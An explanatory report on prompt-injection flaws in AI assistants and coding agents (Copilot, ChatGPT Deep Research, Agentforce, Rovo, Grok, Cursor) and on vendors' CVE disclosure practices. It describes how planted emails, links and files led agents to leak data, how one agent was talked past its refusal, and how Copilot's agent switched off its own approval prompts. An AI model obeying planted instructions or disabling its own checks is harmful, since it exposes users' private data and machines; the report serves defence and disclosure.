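Aim Labs, the research team at Aim Security, reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025. The flaw was in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers a question by searching the user's email, files and chats for relevant passages and adding them to the model's prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Ravia (2025) wrote in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* that Aim had disclosed several attack chains involving the flaw. SC Media's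 *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* describes the steps of the chain Aim demonstrated.

The attacker first emails someone at the company. Microsoft had classifiers to catch injected instructions, but Aim got past them by writing the instructions as if they were for the human recipient. Nothing more happens until the employee asks Copilot about a subject the email mentions. The attacker can make this more likely by sending many emails on different subjects, or one long email with sections on common ones, such as onboarding new staff or taking leave.

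Once Copilot retrieves the email, the model reads the attacker's instructions alongside the company's material. The instructions tell it to pick out sensitive information and add it to the end of a web address on the attacker's server. If anything loads that address, the attacker can read the information in the server's log.

Copilot had two more defences against this. The first removed links to outside sites from its answers, but it missed links written in a less common format. The same gap let the attacker present the address as an image, which a browser loads without a click. The second was a content security policy, a list of the domains from which the browser may load the page's images. The attacker's server wasn't on the list, but a Microsoft Teams domain was, and Teams had a preview feature that fetched images from outside addresses. The browser requested the image through Teams, which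 sent the stolen data to the attacker's server when it fetched the image.

"Zero-click" means the victim doesn't have to click on a link, but they still have to use Copilot. In Aim's demonstration video, the employee asks Copilot about a subject from the attacker's email.

The software developer Simon Willison (2025) wrote in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, a short commentary with the same title as Ravia's post, that similar attacks had already worked against a dozen products. He expects the problem wherever a system combines access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and some way of sending data out. Aim had coined the term "LLM scope violation" for the way an outsider's email could direct the model to data elsewhere in its prompt. Willison thought this didn't need a new name, since it is the same weakness that underlies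 all prompt injection.

Microsoft took about five months to finish the repair. It had a fix ready in April, but further flaws found in May delayed it, according to TechSpot's *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent*. Aim's chief technology officer, Adir Gruss, thought five months was on the very high side. *EchoLeak* (2025), a later paper on the case, dates the server-side fix to May.

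The copy at GCVE (2025) shows that Microsoft reserved CVE-2025-32711 on 9 April and published it on 11 June, with a score of 9.3 and the hosted-service tag. The record has only a dash where the affected versions would normally be listed. SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* shows that Microsoft's notice and Aim's report came out on the same day. heise online's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents* reported that Microsoft told customers they needed to do nothing and that it had published the notice only for transparency. The 2024 policy therefore worked as announced, since Microsoft would have had no reason to publish a record under the older practice.

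Microsoft also said that nobody had exploited the flaw, and CISA's entry in the record, dated 14 June, lists no exploitation. Gruss told Cybersecurity Dive that Copilot's default configuration had left most organisations at risk until recently, but that there was no evidence of attacks on customers. Outsiders would have had trouble finding such evidence. The browser sent the data to a Microsoft domain, so a company watching its own network would have seen what looked like ordinary Teams traffic. Microsoft was the only party well placed to check the last step of the attack, and it didn't explain in its statement how it did so.

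### Reprompt, SearchLeak and CoSnitch

In 2026 the security company Varonis published three more attacks on Microsoft's assistants. Each requires the victim to click once on a link to a genuine Microsoft address that contains the attacker's prompt.

| Attack | Product | Reported to Microsoft | Fixed | CVE identifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | January 2025 | May 2025 | CVE-2025-32711, published 11 June 2025 |
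| Reprompt | Copilot Personal | 31 August 2025 | 13 January 2026 | None given by Varonis |
| SearchLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise | Date not given | By 15 June 2026 | CVE-2026-42824, assigned 4 June 2026 |
| CoSnitch | Copilot Personal | December 2025 | 18 August 2026 | CVE-2026-24301, published 18 August 2026 |

Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) describes an attack on the consumer version of Copilot in which clicking a link made Copilot run the attacker's prompt inside the victim's session. Copilot's safeguard against leaking data to outside sites applied only to the first web request, so the researchers told Copilot to do everything twice. The attacker's server could then send further instructions, each based on Copilot's previous answer, even after the victim had closed the chat.

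Varonis gives no CVE identifier for Reprompt. Microsoft may still have assigned one, since its records have generic titles and don't use the researchers' nicknames. If it didn't, it may have rated the flaw below critical, in which case its policy didn't require a CVE. Reprompt's effect on a consumer product can't fully explain a missing CVE, because CoSnitch affected the same product and received one.

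Red Hot Cyber reported that Microsoft had distributed the fix in its monthly security release on 13 January and advised users to install the latest Windows updates. But Copilot Personal runs on Microsoft's servers, and Varonis said only that Microsoft had confirmed the patch. Without a CVE record, a user who read both accounts couldn't be sure whether there was anything to install. A record marked "customer action not required" would have settled this.

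Microsoft assigned CVE-2026-42824 to SearchLeak on 4 June 2026, according to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*, and Varonis published its account 11 days later. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a chain of three weaknesses that worked only in combination. Copilot's search page treated the text in a link as instructions as well as search terms. Copilot's safeguard turned images in an answer into harmless text only once the answer was complete, but the browser loaded them while the answer was still appearing. The content security policy allowed requests to Bing, which would fetch an image from any address it was given. The CVE rules recommend one identifier for such a chain.

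The single identifier for CoSnitch, CVE-2026-24301, is harder to justify. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) lists three vulnerabilities. The first made a prompt run as soon as the victim opened a link. The second let that prompt read connected services, such as the victim's Gmail account, and send out their contents by having Copilot fetch web pages. The third was an indirect injection. When a user asked Copilot to summarise a malicious page, hidden text on the page could add the attacker's instructions to Copilot's long-term memory. This attack needed no special link, so Microsoft could presumably have fixed it separately from the first, and separately fixable flaws should get separate identifiers. Microsoft's notice describes the flaw only as an information disclosure caused by command injection, so it isn't clear whether the CVE covers the memory flaw.

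Varonis reported CoSnitch eight months before Microsoft fixed it. Microsoft's notice credits a Varonis researcher, a second outside finder and a Microsoft employee with finding the flaw. Microsoft recorded no exploitation, and Varonis said it had seen none.

Microsoft has handled other researchers' findings the same way. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes several ways to extract data from Copilot or plant instructions in its memory, which the author reported in 2025. Microsoft assigned CVE-2026-24299, and the record came out on 19 March 2026 with the hosted-service tag (GCVE, 2026). EchoLeak's record and a third notice, Microsoft's *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, have the same title, "M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability", so a reader going by title needs the CVE numbers to tell the three flaws apart.

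### What other cloud vendors do

Google Cloud announced a similar policy in late 2024. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Cloud to Assign CVEs to Critical Vulnerabilities*, the company would assign CVEs to critical flaws in its products even when customers had nothing to patch, and would use the same hosted-service tag. Its recent notices fit that policy. On 13 July 2026, Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* listed CVE-2026-14934, a critical flaw that let a user of one organisation's account take over another organisation's code repositories in three Google services. Google had already fixed it, and customers didn't need to do anything. A neighbouring bulletin for a medium-severity flaw has no CVE.

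AWS's *Vulnerability Reporting*, the policy of Amazon's cloud division, sets a different test. The flaw must affect a publicly available product and score at least 4.0 under CVSS. It must also either require customers to act or assess the possible impact, or be public or likely to become public. Amazon therefore accepts much less severe flaws than Microsoft and Google have promised to record, but severity alone is not enough.

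OpenAI generally excludes flaws on its own servers, but refusing every flaw solely because it is hosted would conflict with rule 4.2.3.

Two hypothetical cases show how these policies differ. Suppose an outside researcher finds a medium-severity injection flaw in a hosted assistant, the vendor fixes it on its servers, and the researcher plans to publish. Under Amazon's policy, the flaw would get a CVE, but the promises from Microsoft and Google wouldn't cover it. Now suppose a vendor's own engineer finds a critical flaw and fixes it before anyone outside notices. Microsoft and Google have promised a CVE for that flaw. Amazon's policy would require one only if customers needed to assess the impact or the flaw might become public. OpenAI would probably assign no identifier in either case.

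### Are these records just noise?

People who manage patches have good reason to find these records a nuisance, since there is nothing for them to update and the severity scores put the records at the top of the queue. Security Point Break's *Microsoft Quietly Patches 8 Critical Cloud Vulnerabilities* reports that on one day in May 2026 Microsoft published eight records, five with the maximum score of 10, for services that only Microsoft could repair.

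Microsoft's filters help people who read its own guide, but the records also spread to databases and security products that don't always include the same information. SentinelOne, a security company, recommends on its EchoLeak page that readers validate command inputs, restrict network access to the affected service, and isolate the affected system if they can't patch it immediately. Customers can't add input validation to Microsoft's servers or isolate them, and they had no patch to apply. The record also creates work for companies with no connection to Copilot. Red Hat, for example, has published a machine-readable statement, now in its third version, that lists a product as not affected by EchoLeak.

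"No action required" applies only to the flaw the vendor has just fixed, and a company still chooses what its assistant can read. After EchoLeak, Ensar Seker of the security firm SOCRadar recommended that organisations stop tools like Copilot from taking in external email. After SearchLeak, ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* advised administrators to reassess who has access to what in Microsoft 365. Measures like these would also limit the damage from the next flaw. This is the risk assessment that rule 4.2.2.2 mentions. It is the job of whoever decides how the company uses the assistant, who may not be the person who installs patches.

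A record can also prompt a company to check whether it was attacked before the fix. This might matter in a case like CoSnitch, where Varonis found that instructions planted in Copilot's memory survived a password change and stayed active until the user deleted them by hand. Microsoft's notice doesn't mention memory, so users can't assume that the server-side fix also removed instructions planted earlier. Anyone worried about this would have to check Copilot's memory settings, even though Microsoft correctly said that fixing the vulnerability required no customer action.

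The records are of little help to investigators. Attackers had exploited one of the three flaws from late 2024, CVE-2024-49035 in the Partner Network website. Microsoft's notice at first contradicted itself about whether this had happened. After SecurityWeek asked, Microsoft corrected the notice and confirmed the exploitation, but wouldn't give any details. Customers therefore knew that there had been an attack, but not when it happened or what to look for. EchoLeak's record also has no start date for the exposure.

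Comparing vendors is the weakest reason for publishing these records. A buyer who counted CVEs for hosted assistants would find several for Microsoft's and might find none for a competitor's, but the difference could come entirely from the vendors' disclosure policies, and counting would penalise the vendor that disclosed more. Buyers can make better use of the records by asking a competitor whether its assistant ever had a flaw like EchoLeak and whether it would have told anyone.

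These CVEs can also help other developers learn, as EchoLeak and SearchLeak show. In both attacks, the browser's list of approved domains included a Microsoft service (Teams in EchoLeak and, a year later, Bing in SearchLeak) that would fetch any outside address on request. Developers of other assistants can check for the same mistake, as Varonis recommends. But almost everything in that comparison comes from the researchers' own accounts. Microsoft's description of EchoLeak in the CVE record is a single sentence that mentions neither the email nor Teams. Readers can still find the details through the CVE number, because the CVE Program has added a link to Aim's account to the record. When a vendor's own staff find and fix a flaw, there may be no outside account to link to, and other developers may have only the vendor's one-sentence description to learn from.

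## Silent server-side fixes

When a vendor fixes a flaw in a hosted assistant without publishing a CVE record or an advisory, customers usually learn about the flaw only if the person who found it tells them. Several injection flaws in assistants from GitHub, Salesforce, OpenAI and Atlassian became public this way in 2025 and 2026.

### Four repairs and who announced them

CamoLeak was a flaw in Copilot Chat on GitHub's website. GitHub lets people hide comments in the description of a pull request, a proposed change to a project's code. Legit Security's *CamoLeak* describes how a researcher hid instructions for Copilot in such a comment. When another user asked Copilot to explain the pull request, Copilot also read the hidden instructions, and it had access to any private repository that user could open.

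Getting the data out was harder because GitHub's content security policy blocks images from domains that GitHub doesn't own. Outside images have to come through a GitHub server called Camo, which fetches an address only if GitHub has signed it in advance, so Copilot couldn't invent an image address containing stolen text. The researcher prepared one signed address for every letter and symbol, then asked Copilot to play a game in which it spelled out the private text as a row of invisible images. The attacker could read the text from the order of the image requests. In one test, Copilot spelled out the description of an undisclosed vulnerability in a private project. To fix the flaw, GitHub had stopped Copilot Chat from displaying any images by 14 August 2025.

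ForcedLeak affected Agentforce, Salesforce's product for running AI agents on a company's customer records. Many companies have a web form where visitors leave their details, and Salesforce stores each entry as a sales lead. An attacker could type instructions into the form and wait for an agent to process the lead. According to BeyondMachines, Noma Labs researchers paid $5 for an expired domain that was still on Salesforce's approved list, and the data left through that domain. Noma Labs reported the flaw on 28 July 2025, according to Nudge Security's timeline. On 8 September Salesforce secured the domain again and began blocking links to addresses that a customer's administrator hadn't approved.

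The ShadowLeak attack targeted ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, which spends up to half an hour reading websites and, if connected, the user's Gmail account. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an email with hidden instructions to find an employee's name and address, then open a web address containing them. The agent refused the first, direct versions. It complied once the email claimed that the agent had full authorisation, told it to keep trying after failures, and asked it to encode the data first, supposedly for security. The final version worked in every test.

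OpenAI's servers sent the stolen data, so nothing passed through the victim's browser or company network. Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling Radware, which had no confirmation of the fix until OpenAI marked the report as resolved about a month later, on 3 September.

Atlassian's assistant, Rovo, searches a company's Jira tickets, Confluence pages, and connected services such as Slack. Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) describes a link to a genuine Atlassian address that carried the attacker's prompt, much like Reprompt in Microsoft's Copilot. After one click, Rovo would collect company data and could use its web-research agent to send it out. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the test extracted a private key for a software service, that Atlassian fixed the flaw on 8 July 2026, and that the report earned $6,000. This was the least silent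 of the four fixes, because the public report on Bugcrowd, a bug bounty platform, gives the date the flaw was fixed. Searches of the NVD a month later found no CVE.

### Two flaws with no confirmed fix

A second security company, PromptArmor, found another way to make Rovo leak data. In its example, an employee uploads a document with hidden instructions and asks Rovo to organise some tickets. The instructions make Rovo add the tickets' contents to a web address on the attacker's server and open it. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* says this works even when an administrator has switched off web search, because Rovo opens addresses with a separate tool. PromptArmor told Atlassian on 23 May 2026, received a case number, followed up twice and published on 5 August after hearing nothing more.

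The other flaw was in Grok, xAI's assistant. Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* describes a web page that carries encrypted instructions, so a filter scanning the page detects only scrambled characters. When a user asks Grok to summarise the page, Grok decrypts the instructions with its own code tool and follows them. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) explains that the instructions direct Grok to build a supposed decryption key from the user's data and send it to the attacker. Adversa's attack succeeded in roughly 40% of about 20 attempts, according to The AI Downside's *Grok Can Be Tricked Into Handing Your Chat History* (2026).

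SecurityWeek's *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* reported that Adversa told xAI about the Grok bypass on 3 June and tried again on 4 and 10 August without getting an answer. The same technique got past Gemini's safety rules, but Adversa didn't report that to Google, whose disclosure programme excludes jailbreaks.

| Flaw and product | Reported | Fixed | CVE identifier | Vendor's public notice | First public account |
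|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CamoLeak, GitHub Copilot Chat | Found June 2025, report date not given | By 14 August 2025 | None given by Legit Security | None given by Legit Security | Legit Security, 8 October 2025 |
| ForcedLeak, Salesforce Agentforce | 28 July 2025 | 8 September 2025 | None found | General notice about approved links | Noma Labs, 25 September 2025 |
| ShadowLeak, ChatGPT Deep Research | 18 June 2025 | Early August 2025 | None given by Radware | None given by Radware | Radware, 18 September 2025 |
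| RovoBlast, Atlassian Rovo | Date not given | 8 July 2026 | None found by 8 August 2026 | None found apart from the Bugcrowd report | Bugcrowd report, then Varonis on 7 August 2026 |
| Second flaw in Atlassian Rovo | 23 May 2026 | No fix confirmed by 8 August 2026 | None found by 8 August 2026 | None found | PromptArmor, 5 August 2026 |
| Encrypted instructions, Grok | 3 June 2026 | Still working on 19 August 2026 | None by late August 2026 | None by late August 2026 | Adversa AI, August 2026 |

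Finders published their full accounts of the four repaired flaws between 17 and 55 days after the fix. The table can include only flaws whose finders chose to publish, so it leaves out those found by a vendor's own engineers or by outsiders who stayed quiet. As a result, nobody outside the vendors can say how common silent fixes are.

### Why the rules allow it

The CVE Program leaves both conditions in rule 4.2.2.2 to the CNA's judgement. A vendor breaks no rule by deciding that the harm wasn't significant and that customers had nothing to assess.

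If the vendor keeps the flaw private, rule 4.2.5 prohibits assigning it a CVE identifier. This makes sense for a public catalogue, because an identifier with no public information about the flaw would help nobody.

The prohibition ends once the flaw is public or someone is expected to publish it, and all six flaws in the table reached that point. Rule 4.2.2.1 then recommends that a CNA assign an identifier whenever it has reasonable evidence of a vulnerability within its scope, however small the harm. Under rule 4.2.7 the CNA should do so whether or not a fix exists, so the Grok flaw could have received an identifier while it was still exploitable.

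An outsider can also seek a CVE ID by taking a public flaw to a Root after the vendor refuses to assign one. OpenAI's policy seems to rule out CVE IDs for flaws on its own servers in advance, so someone who wanted one for ShadowLeak today could probably go to a Root without waiting for OpenAI to reply.

Legit Security, Radware and Varonis don't mention asking for a CVE in their accounts of the flaws, so the numbers may be missing partly because the finders chose not to request them. A security company gains little from a CVE number when it has a memorable name for the flaw and a report to publish under that name.

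### What customers lose

Checking for past attacks requires knowing when the flaw was open and what an attack would have looked like. After ForcedLeak, Nudge Security advised companies to search recent leads for image tags and text that reads like an instruction. Companies could do this because they hold those leads themselves, but they had no reason to until Noma published its findings, 17 days after the fix. Without a start date for the flaw, they also had to guess how far back to search.

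A customer checking for RovoBlast could search its logs, but Varonis warns that the activity would look like normal research. The customer can instead search its old email for "rovoChatPrompt", the link parameter that carried the prompt. For ShadowLeak, a customer could search mailboxes for messages with hidden text, but only OpenAI could see which addresses its agent had opened.

Silent fixes also weaken supplier reviews, because a buyer who searches a CVE database for these products won't find the flaws. Press reports aren't a reliable substitute. VPNCentral's *Hackers exploited GitHub Copilot flaw to exfiltrate sensitive data from private repositories* lists CamoLeak as CVE-2025-59145, but that number belongs to CVE Program's *color-name@2.0.1 contains malware after npm account takeover* (2025), an unrelated record about malicious code in a small JavaScript package. A reviewer who trusted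 the article could ask developers to remove a package they had never used. VPNCentral also reports in its headline that hackers exploited the flaw, while Legit Security describes only its own tests.

The two Rovo flaws show how hard it is to confirm a fix from outside. Atlassian repaired the link flaw on 8 July, and PromptArmor described the document flaw as open on 5 August. The Hacker News couldn't establish whether the July repair had affected the document flaw. An administrator who had read only that Atlassian had fixed a data leak in Rovo might reasonably have assumed that both flaws were closed, whereas separate CVE identifiers would have distinguished them.

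Testing the product yourself is a poor way to confirm a fix when an attack works only some of the time. If the Grok attack succeeded on 40% of independent attempts, a tester would see three failures in a row about 22% of the time (0.6³) even if xAI had changed nothing. Six failures in a row would bring that chance below 5%, but the tester would still have evidence about only one version of the attack. Radware writes that many variations of its email would have worked before OpenAI's fix, and a customer can't tell whether a fix stopped all of them or only the one in the report.

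### A fix with no version to name

A hosted assistant keeps the same name when the vendor replaces the model, rewrites its hidden instructions, or retrains the filter that checks incoming text. The vendor may also release a change to some users before others, so two customers can have different protection on the same day.

Some repairs only make an attack less likely to succeed. A retrained filter might cut the success rate from 40% to 2%, which helps a great deal, but the vendor still couldn't truthfully say the flaw was gone. GitHub's repair was more clear-cut because Copilot Chat stopped displaying images.

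The CVE Program's rules can handle most of the difficulties of recording a server-side fix, though a record without a version number is less precise. Rule 5.1.3 lets a CNA identify the affected product by date as well as by version, so a record for CamoLeak could have listed Copilot Chat before 14 August 2025 as affected. For a gradual release, the vendor could give the date the fix reached the last customer. If a fix is incomplete, rule 4.2.8 lets the CNA keep using the same identifier or assign a new one for what remains.

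### The vendors' case

Customers had to act on the ForcedLeak fix, so the simplest argument for staying silent, that they have nothing to do, didn't apply. Administrators had to list every outside address their agents used, or Salesforce would block the links, according to TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI*. In its notice, Salesforce presented the change as a general defence against prompt injection. The company confirmed the flaw to journalists, in a statement quoted by Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*, but its advisory page, *Security Advisories*, had no entry for ForcedLeak in early October 2025.

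The same page also shows that Salesforce sometimes announces fixes that require no action from customers. In June 2025 it posted a notice about a reported issue in another component, saying it had already implemented a fix and customers didn't need to do anything. In November 2024 it told users of Tableau Cloud, its hosted data-analysis service, that it had patched their systems that August.

As with Copilot after EchoLeak, customers may also want to limit what Rovo can access. They can't remove it entirely (Mascellino, 2026, *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant*), but they can block it for particular apps and disconnect services it doesn't need.

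Vendors can also argue that publishing details helps attackers. This argument is strong before the repair. After a server-side fix, it is weaker than it would be for installed software, because no outdated copies remain to attack. In these cases, the finders published the details anyway, and Radware printed one of its attack emails in full. The argument is stronger when a repair only blocks certain wordings, since a detailed notice could help someone find another that works. Even then, a vendor could leave out the wording and still publish the product, the dates and the kind of data at risk.

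A third argument, that hosted assistants change too often for anyone to write a notice for every filter adjustment, is reasonable for routine tuning. The CVE rules already advise against treating every way past an imperfect filter as a vulnerability. But the argument doesn't fit the repaired flaws in the table, because each began with a specific report and ended with a datable fix. Salesforce also published detailed notices that summer about changes it described as precautions against prompt injection. On 14 and 25 August 2025, it listed the individual Agentforce actions, such as resetting a password or cancelling an order, that would now ask for a person's confirmation first. It gave customers only a general notice about a flaw that researchers had shown to work.

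### What the law requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, sets security duties for makers of hardware and software sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents. They must send a national response team and ENISA an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. They must also inform affected users.

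The EU's Cyber Resilience Act doesn't cover every hosted service. It applies to "products with digital elements", which include any remote data processing that the manufacturer designed or is responsible for, if the product couldn't perform one of its functions without that processing. An assistant with a phone or desktop app would probably meet that test, because the app is of little use without the vendor's servers. An assistant used only through a website would generally fall outside the Act. Cloud services have separate duties under the EU's NIS2 directive, but those duties concern significant incidents rather than flaws.

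The reporting duty would rarely prevent a silent fix, even for a product it covers, because it applies only when there is reliable evidence that an attacker has exploited the flaw. A vendor doesn't have to report a flaw that a researcher finds and the vendor repairs before anyone is known to have exploited it. The Hacker News found no report of real attacks in either Rovo disclosure. Vendors also have an incentive not to look hard for exploitation, particularly when only they hold the logs.

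From 11 December 2027, a broader duty will require manufacturers to publish information about vulnerabilities they have fixed once a security update is available, including a description, the affected product, the impact and the severity. The Act doesn't require a CVE identifier, and it doesn't settle how the duty applies to fixes made entirely on a server, where customers never receive an update. If regulators decide that such fixes count, making them silently would become unlawful for many assistants that come with an app.

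Other EU laws have the same gap as the current reporting duty. Article 73 of the AI Act, which Longpre and colleagues cite as an example of emerging rules on incident reporting, covers serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems, a category that wouldn't normally include an office assistant. The General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to report breaches of personal data, but not flaws that could have caused one.

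### Reporting outside the CVE Program

Finders can publish an advisory without the vendor's help. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* covers a flaw that let a link put instructions into ChatGPT. It gives the date of the report, 15 April 2025, and describes OpenAI's repair. Customers can cite this stable page, but they have to know that Tenable found the flaw to look for it.

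Longpre and colleagues compared existing reporting systems and then built FLARE-AI to collect such reports in a common format. Its eight-step form accepts any flaw or incident, even if it would not count as a vulnerability under the CVE rules. The first answers determine which questions follow, and only six fields are required. The finder gets a machine-readable report and can send it from the same form to several AI developers, coordinators such as CERT and MITRE, and public incident databases. Finders who prefer to handle disclosure themselves can download the report without the system storing it.

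This could help with the flaws in the table. A finder who hears nothing from a vendor could send the same report to a coordinator or a public database. The Gemini jailbreak would have been within scope. A standard report could also record the access channel and the date of testing, which matter when there is no version number. But FLARE-AI can't make a vendor reply or confirm a repair, and it won't contain flaws that a vendor finds and fixes without telling anyone.

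Incident databases also need careful reading. The OECD's monitor collects news reports about AI incidents and labels them. Its CamoLeak entry, *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets* (2025), classes the flaw as an incident that led directly to harm, although Legit Security had described a demonstration. Its entry for the Grok flaw, *Grok AI Vulnerability Enables Encrypted Data Exfiltration Attack* (2026), also links the flaw directly to harm and carries an AI-generated summary. A buyer could use these entries to discover that a flaw existed, but would need the finder's account to learn whether anyone had lost data.

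## CVE records for code execution in GitHub Copilot and Cursor

Coding tools fit the CVE system better than hosted assistants, because programmers install them and each copy has a version that a scanner can find and an administrator can replace. It is also simpler to decide whether a flaw needs a CVE identifier, because under rule 4.2.2.2 it should get one if customers have to act, even if the vendor thinks the possible harm is not significant.

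Outsiders can also check the fix by installing the old and new versions and trying the same attack on both. They can't do this with a hosted assistant, because the old version is no longer available once the vendor updates its servers.

CVE records don't fit these flaws perfectly, because the version number identifies only the editor's own code, including its rules about which actions need approval. An administrator can't tell from it how easily the model follows planted text, and Copilot can use models from several companies.

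Three CVE records from August 2025 concern remote code execution, which lets an attacker elsewhere run commands of their choice on the victim's machine.

| CVE identifier | Product | Fault | Reported | Record published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-53773 | GitHub Copilot | The agent could turn off its own approval prompts | June 2025 | 12 August 2025 |
| CVE-2025-54135 (CurXecute) | Cursor | The agent could create a sensitive settings file without approval | 7 July 2025 | 5 August 2025 |
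| CVE-2025-54136 (MCPoison) | Cursor | Approval still applied after someone changed the approved command | 16 July 2025 | 1 August 2025 |

### Copilot: a settings file that turned off approval

CVE-2025-53773 concerns Copilot's agent mode, in which the assistant edits files and runs commands. Johann Rehberger, who writes the security blog Embrace The Red, noticed that the agent could create and change files in the workspace, the folder open in the editor, without asking. It saved the changes to disk before the programmer could review them. Commands normally required approval, but the editor read the approval setting from a file in the same folder.

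The attack in Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* has four steps:

1. The attacker puts instructions where Copilot will read them, such as a source file, a web page or a GitHub issue.
2. The programmer asks Copilot about that material, and the model follows the planted instructions.
3. The agent changes the workspace settings file to turn off all confirmations, creating the file if it doesn't exist.
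4. The new setting takes effect immediately, and the agent runs the attacker's command without asking.

The setting was experimental but shipped in the standard version of the editor on Windows, macOS and Linux. In Rehberger's demonstration the command opened the calculator, a common harmless way to show that an attacker could have run something else. He also tried writing the instructions in invisible characters, which worked several times but was much less reliable, and models often refused.

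A second team, at the company Persistent Security, planted its instructions in a README, the file that introduces a project to newcomers. According to the company's *Part III*, the programmer only had to ask Copilot to review the code. The attack worked with GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini, among other models. Models from three companies followed the instructions under the same editor permissions, which is good evidence that the repair should be made to those permissions.

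Persistent Security also called the flaw "wormable", meaning that an infected project could make Copilot copy the instructions into other projects, whose users would spread them further. It had shown the instructions moving from one component of a project into the main repository but had not yet published its demonstration of self-replicating prompts. CISA's entry in the record, however, rates the attack as one that attackers can't reliably automate.

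Rehberger reported the flaw to Microsoft on 29 June 2025. Microsoft reproduced it and told him a few weeks later that it was already tracking the issue and would have a patch by August. Persistent Security had also reported the flaw in June, and Rehberger says another researcher, Ari Marzuk, apparently found it in parallel. If three parties found it at about the same time, an attacker could plausibly have found it too, although CISA listed no exploitation the day after the CVE record came out.

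MITRE's public record, *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), shows that Microsoft reserved the CVE identifier on 9 July and published it on 12 August with that month's security updates. It lists the affected versions of Visual Studio 2022 as 17.14.0 up to but not including 17.14.12, a range that scanners can check for. Both finders had demonstrated the attack in a different editor, Visual Studio Code.

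Neither Microsoft's record nor Rehberger's post describes what the patch changed. This matters because the file containing the approval setting was only one of those an attacker could use. When Microsoft asked for more information, Rehberger said the agent could also write to a file of automated tasks and to the list of outside tools the editor starts. Programmers who use several agents often keep the agents' settings in the same project folder, so one agent could loosen another's restrictions. He argues that, ideally, the agent would need a person's approval before changing any file.

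Persistent Security had also reported the problem to GitLab, whose Duo assistant had a similar weakness. GitLab patched it before opening its agent platform to the public, so users of the public release should not have needed to update.

### CurXecute: approval to edit, but not to create

Cursor is an AI code editor that had more than a million users by January 2025, according to Tenable's *CVE-2025-54135, CVE-2025-54136*. Both of its August records involve the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI agents to outside tools and data through programs called MCP servers. A settings file lists the command that starts each server, so anyone who can write to that file can choose a command for the computer to run.

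The MCP file is a dotfile, a file whose name or folder begins with a dot and which usually holds settings. Cursor's agent could write to ordinary files in the workspace without approval, but it had to ask before editing a dotfile. It did not have to ask before creating one, according to MITRE's record *Cursor Agent is vulnerable to prompt injection via MCP Special Files* (2025). If a project had no MCP file yet, planted text could make the agent create one containing the attacker's command, and Cursor would run it.

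Aim Labs, which also discovered EchoLeak, found this flaw and named it CurXecute. *When Public Prompts Turn Into Local Shells* (Abu, 2025) describes a demonstration in which a programmer has connected Cursor to the workplace chat service Slack. The attacker posts a message in a public channel. When the programmer asks Cursor to summarise their messages, the agent reads the attacker's message and adds an entry to the MCP file, and Cursor starts that entry immediately.

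Abu attributes the flaw to the timing of approval, which differs slightly from the explanation in the CVE record. In his account, Cursor saved the agent's suggested edit to disk before the programmer had accepted it, and started any new server as soon as its entry appeared in the file. The command had already run by the time the programmer could click "reject".

The two accounts are hard to reconcile completely. The record describes an attack on a project without an MCP file, while the programmer in Aim's demonstration had already added an MCP server. Cursor may have had both faults, or the demonstration may have used Cursor's user-wide list while the record describes the list for a single project. Someone who read only the record might have concluded that an existing MCP file protected them, but Aim's account suggests that it didn't.

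Aim reported the flaw on 7 July 2025, and Cursor's developers merged a patch into their main branch the next day, for release in version 1.3. The CVE record instead lists 1.3.9 as the fixed version. GitHub, whose Copilot competes with Cursor, assigned the identifier as the CNA.

Aim, which found the flaw, published its account on 1 August, before Cursor issued a notice. French, in *Cursor flaw risks RCE from prompt injections on MCP server, researchers say*, then found no advisory for the flaw on Cursor's security page. The record appeared on 5 August. Until then, customers could look up the CVE number in Aim's post but had no statement from Cursor to compare with it.

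### MCPoison: changing a command after approval

CVE-2025-54136 involves the same kind of file, but an attacker can exploit it without manipulating a language model. When a programmer first opened a project with an MCP entry, Cursor displayed a prompt to allow or reject the entry. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) found that Cursor then stored the approval under the entry's name and didn't check whether the entry's command had changed.

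The attacker could be a colleague or an outside contributor with permission to change a shared project. They would add an entry with a harmless command, wait for the victim to approve it, and then replace the command while keeping the entry's name. Cursor would run the new command without a prompt, and again every time the victim opened the project, which gave the attacker lasting access.

According to the MITRE record, *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025), the attacker needs either write access to a branch the victim is using, in a project whose MCP servers the victim has already approved, or some way to write files on the victim's machine. CurXecute required much less access. In Aim's example, anyone who could post in a public Slack channel could start the attack.

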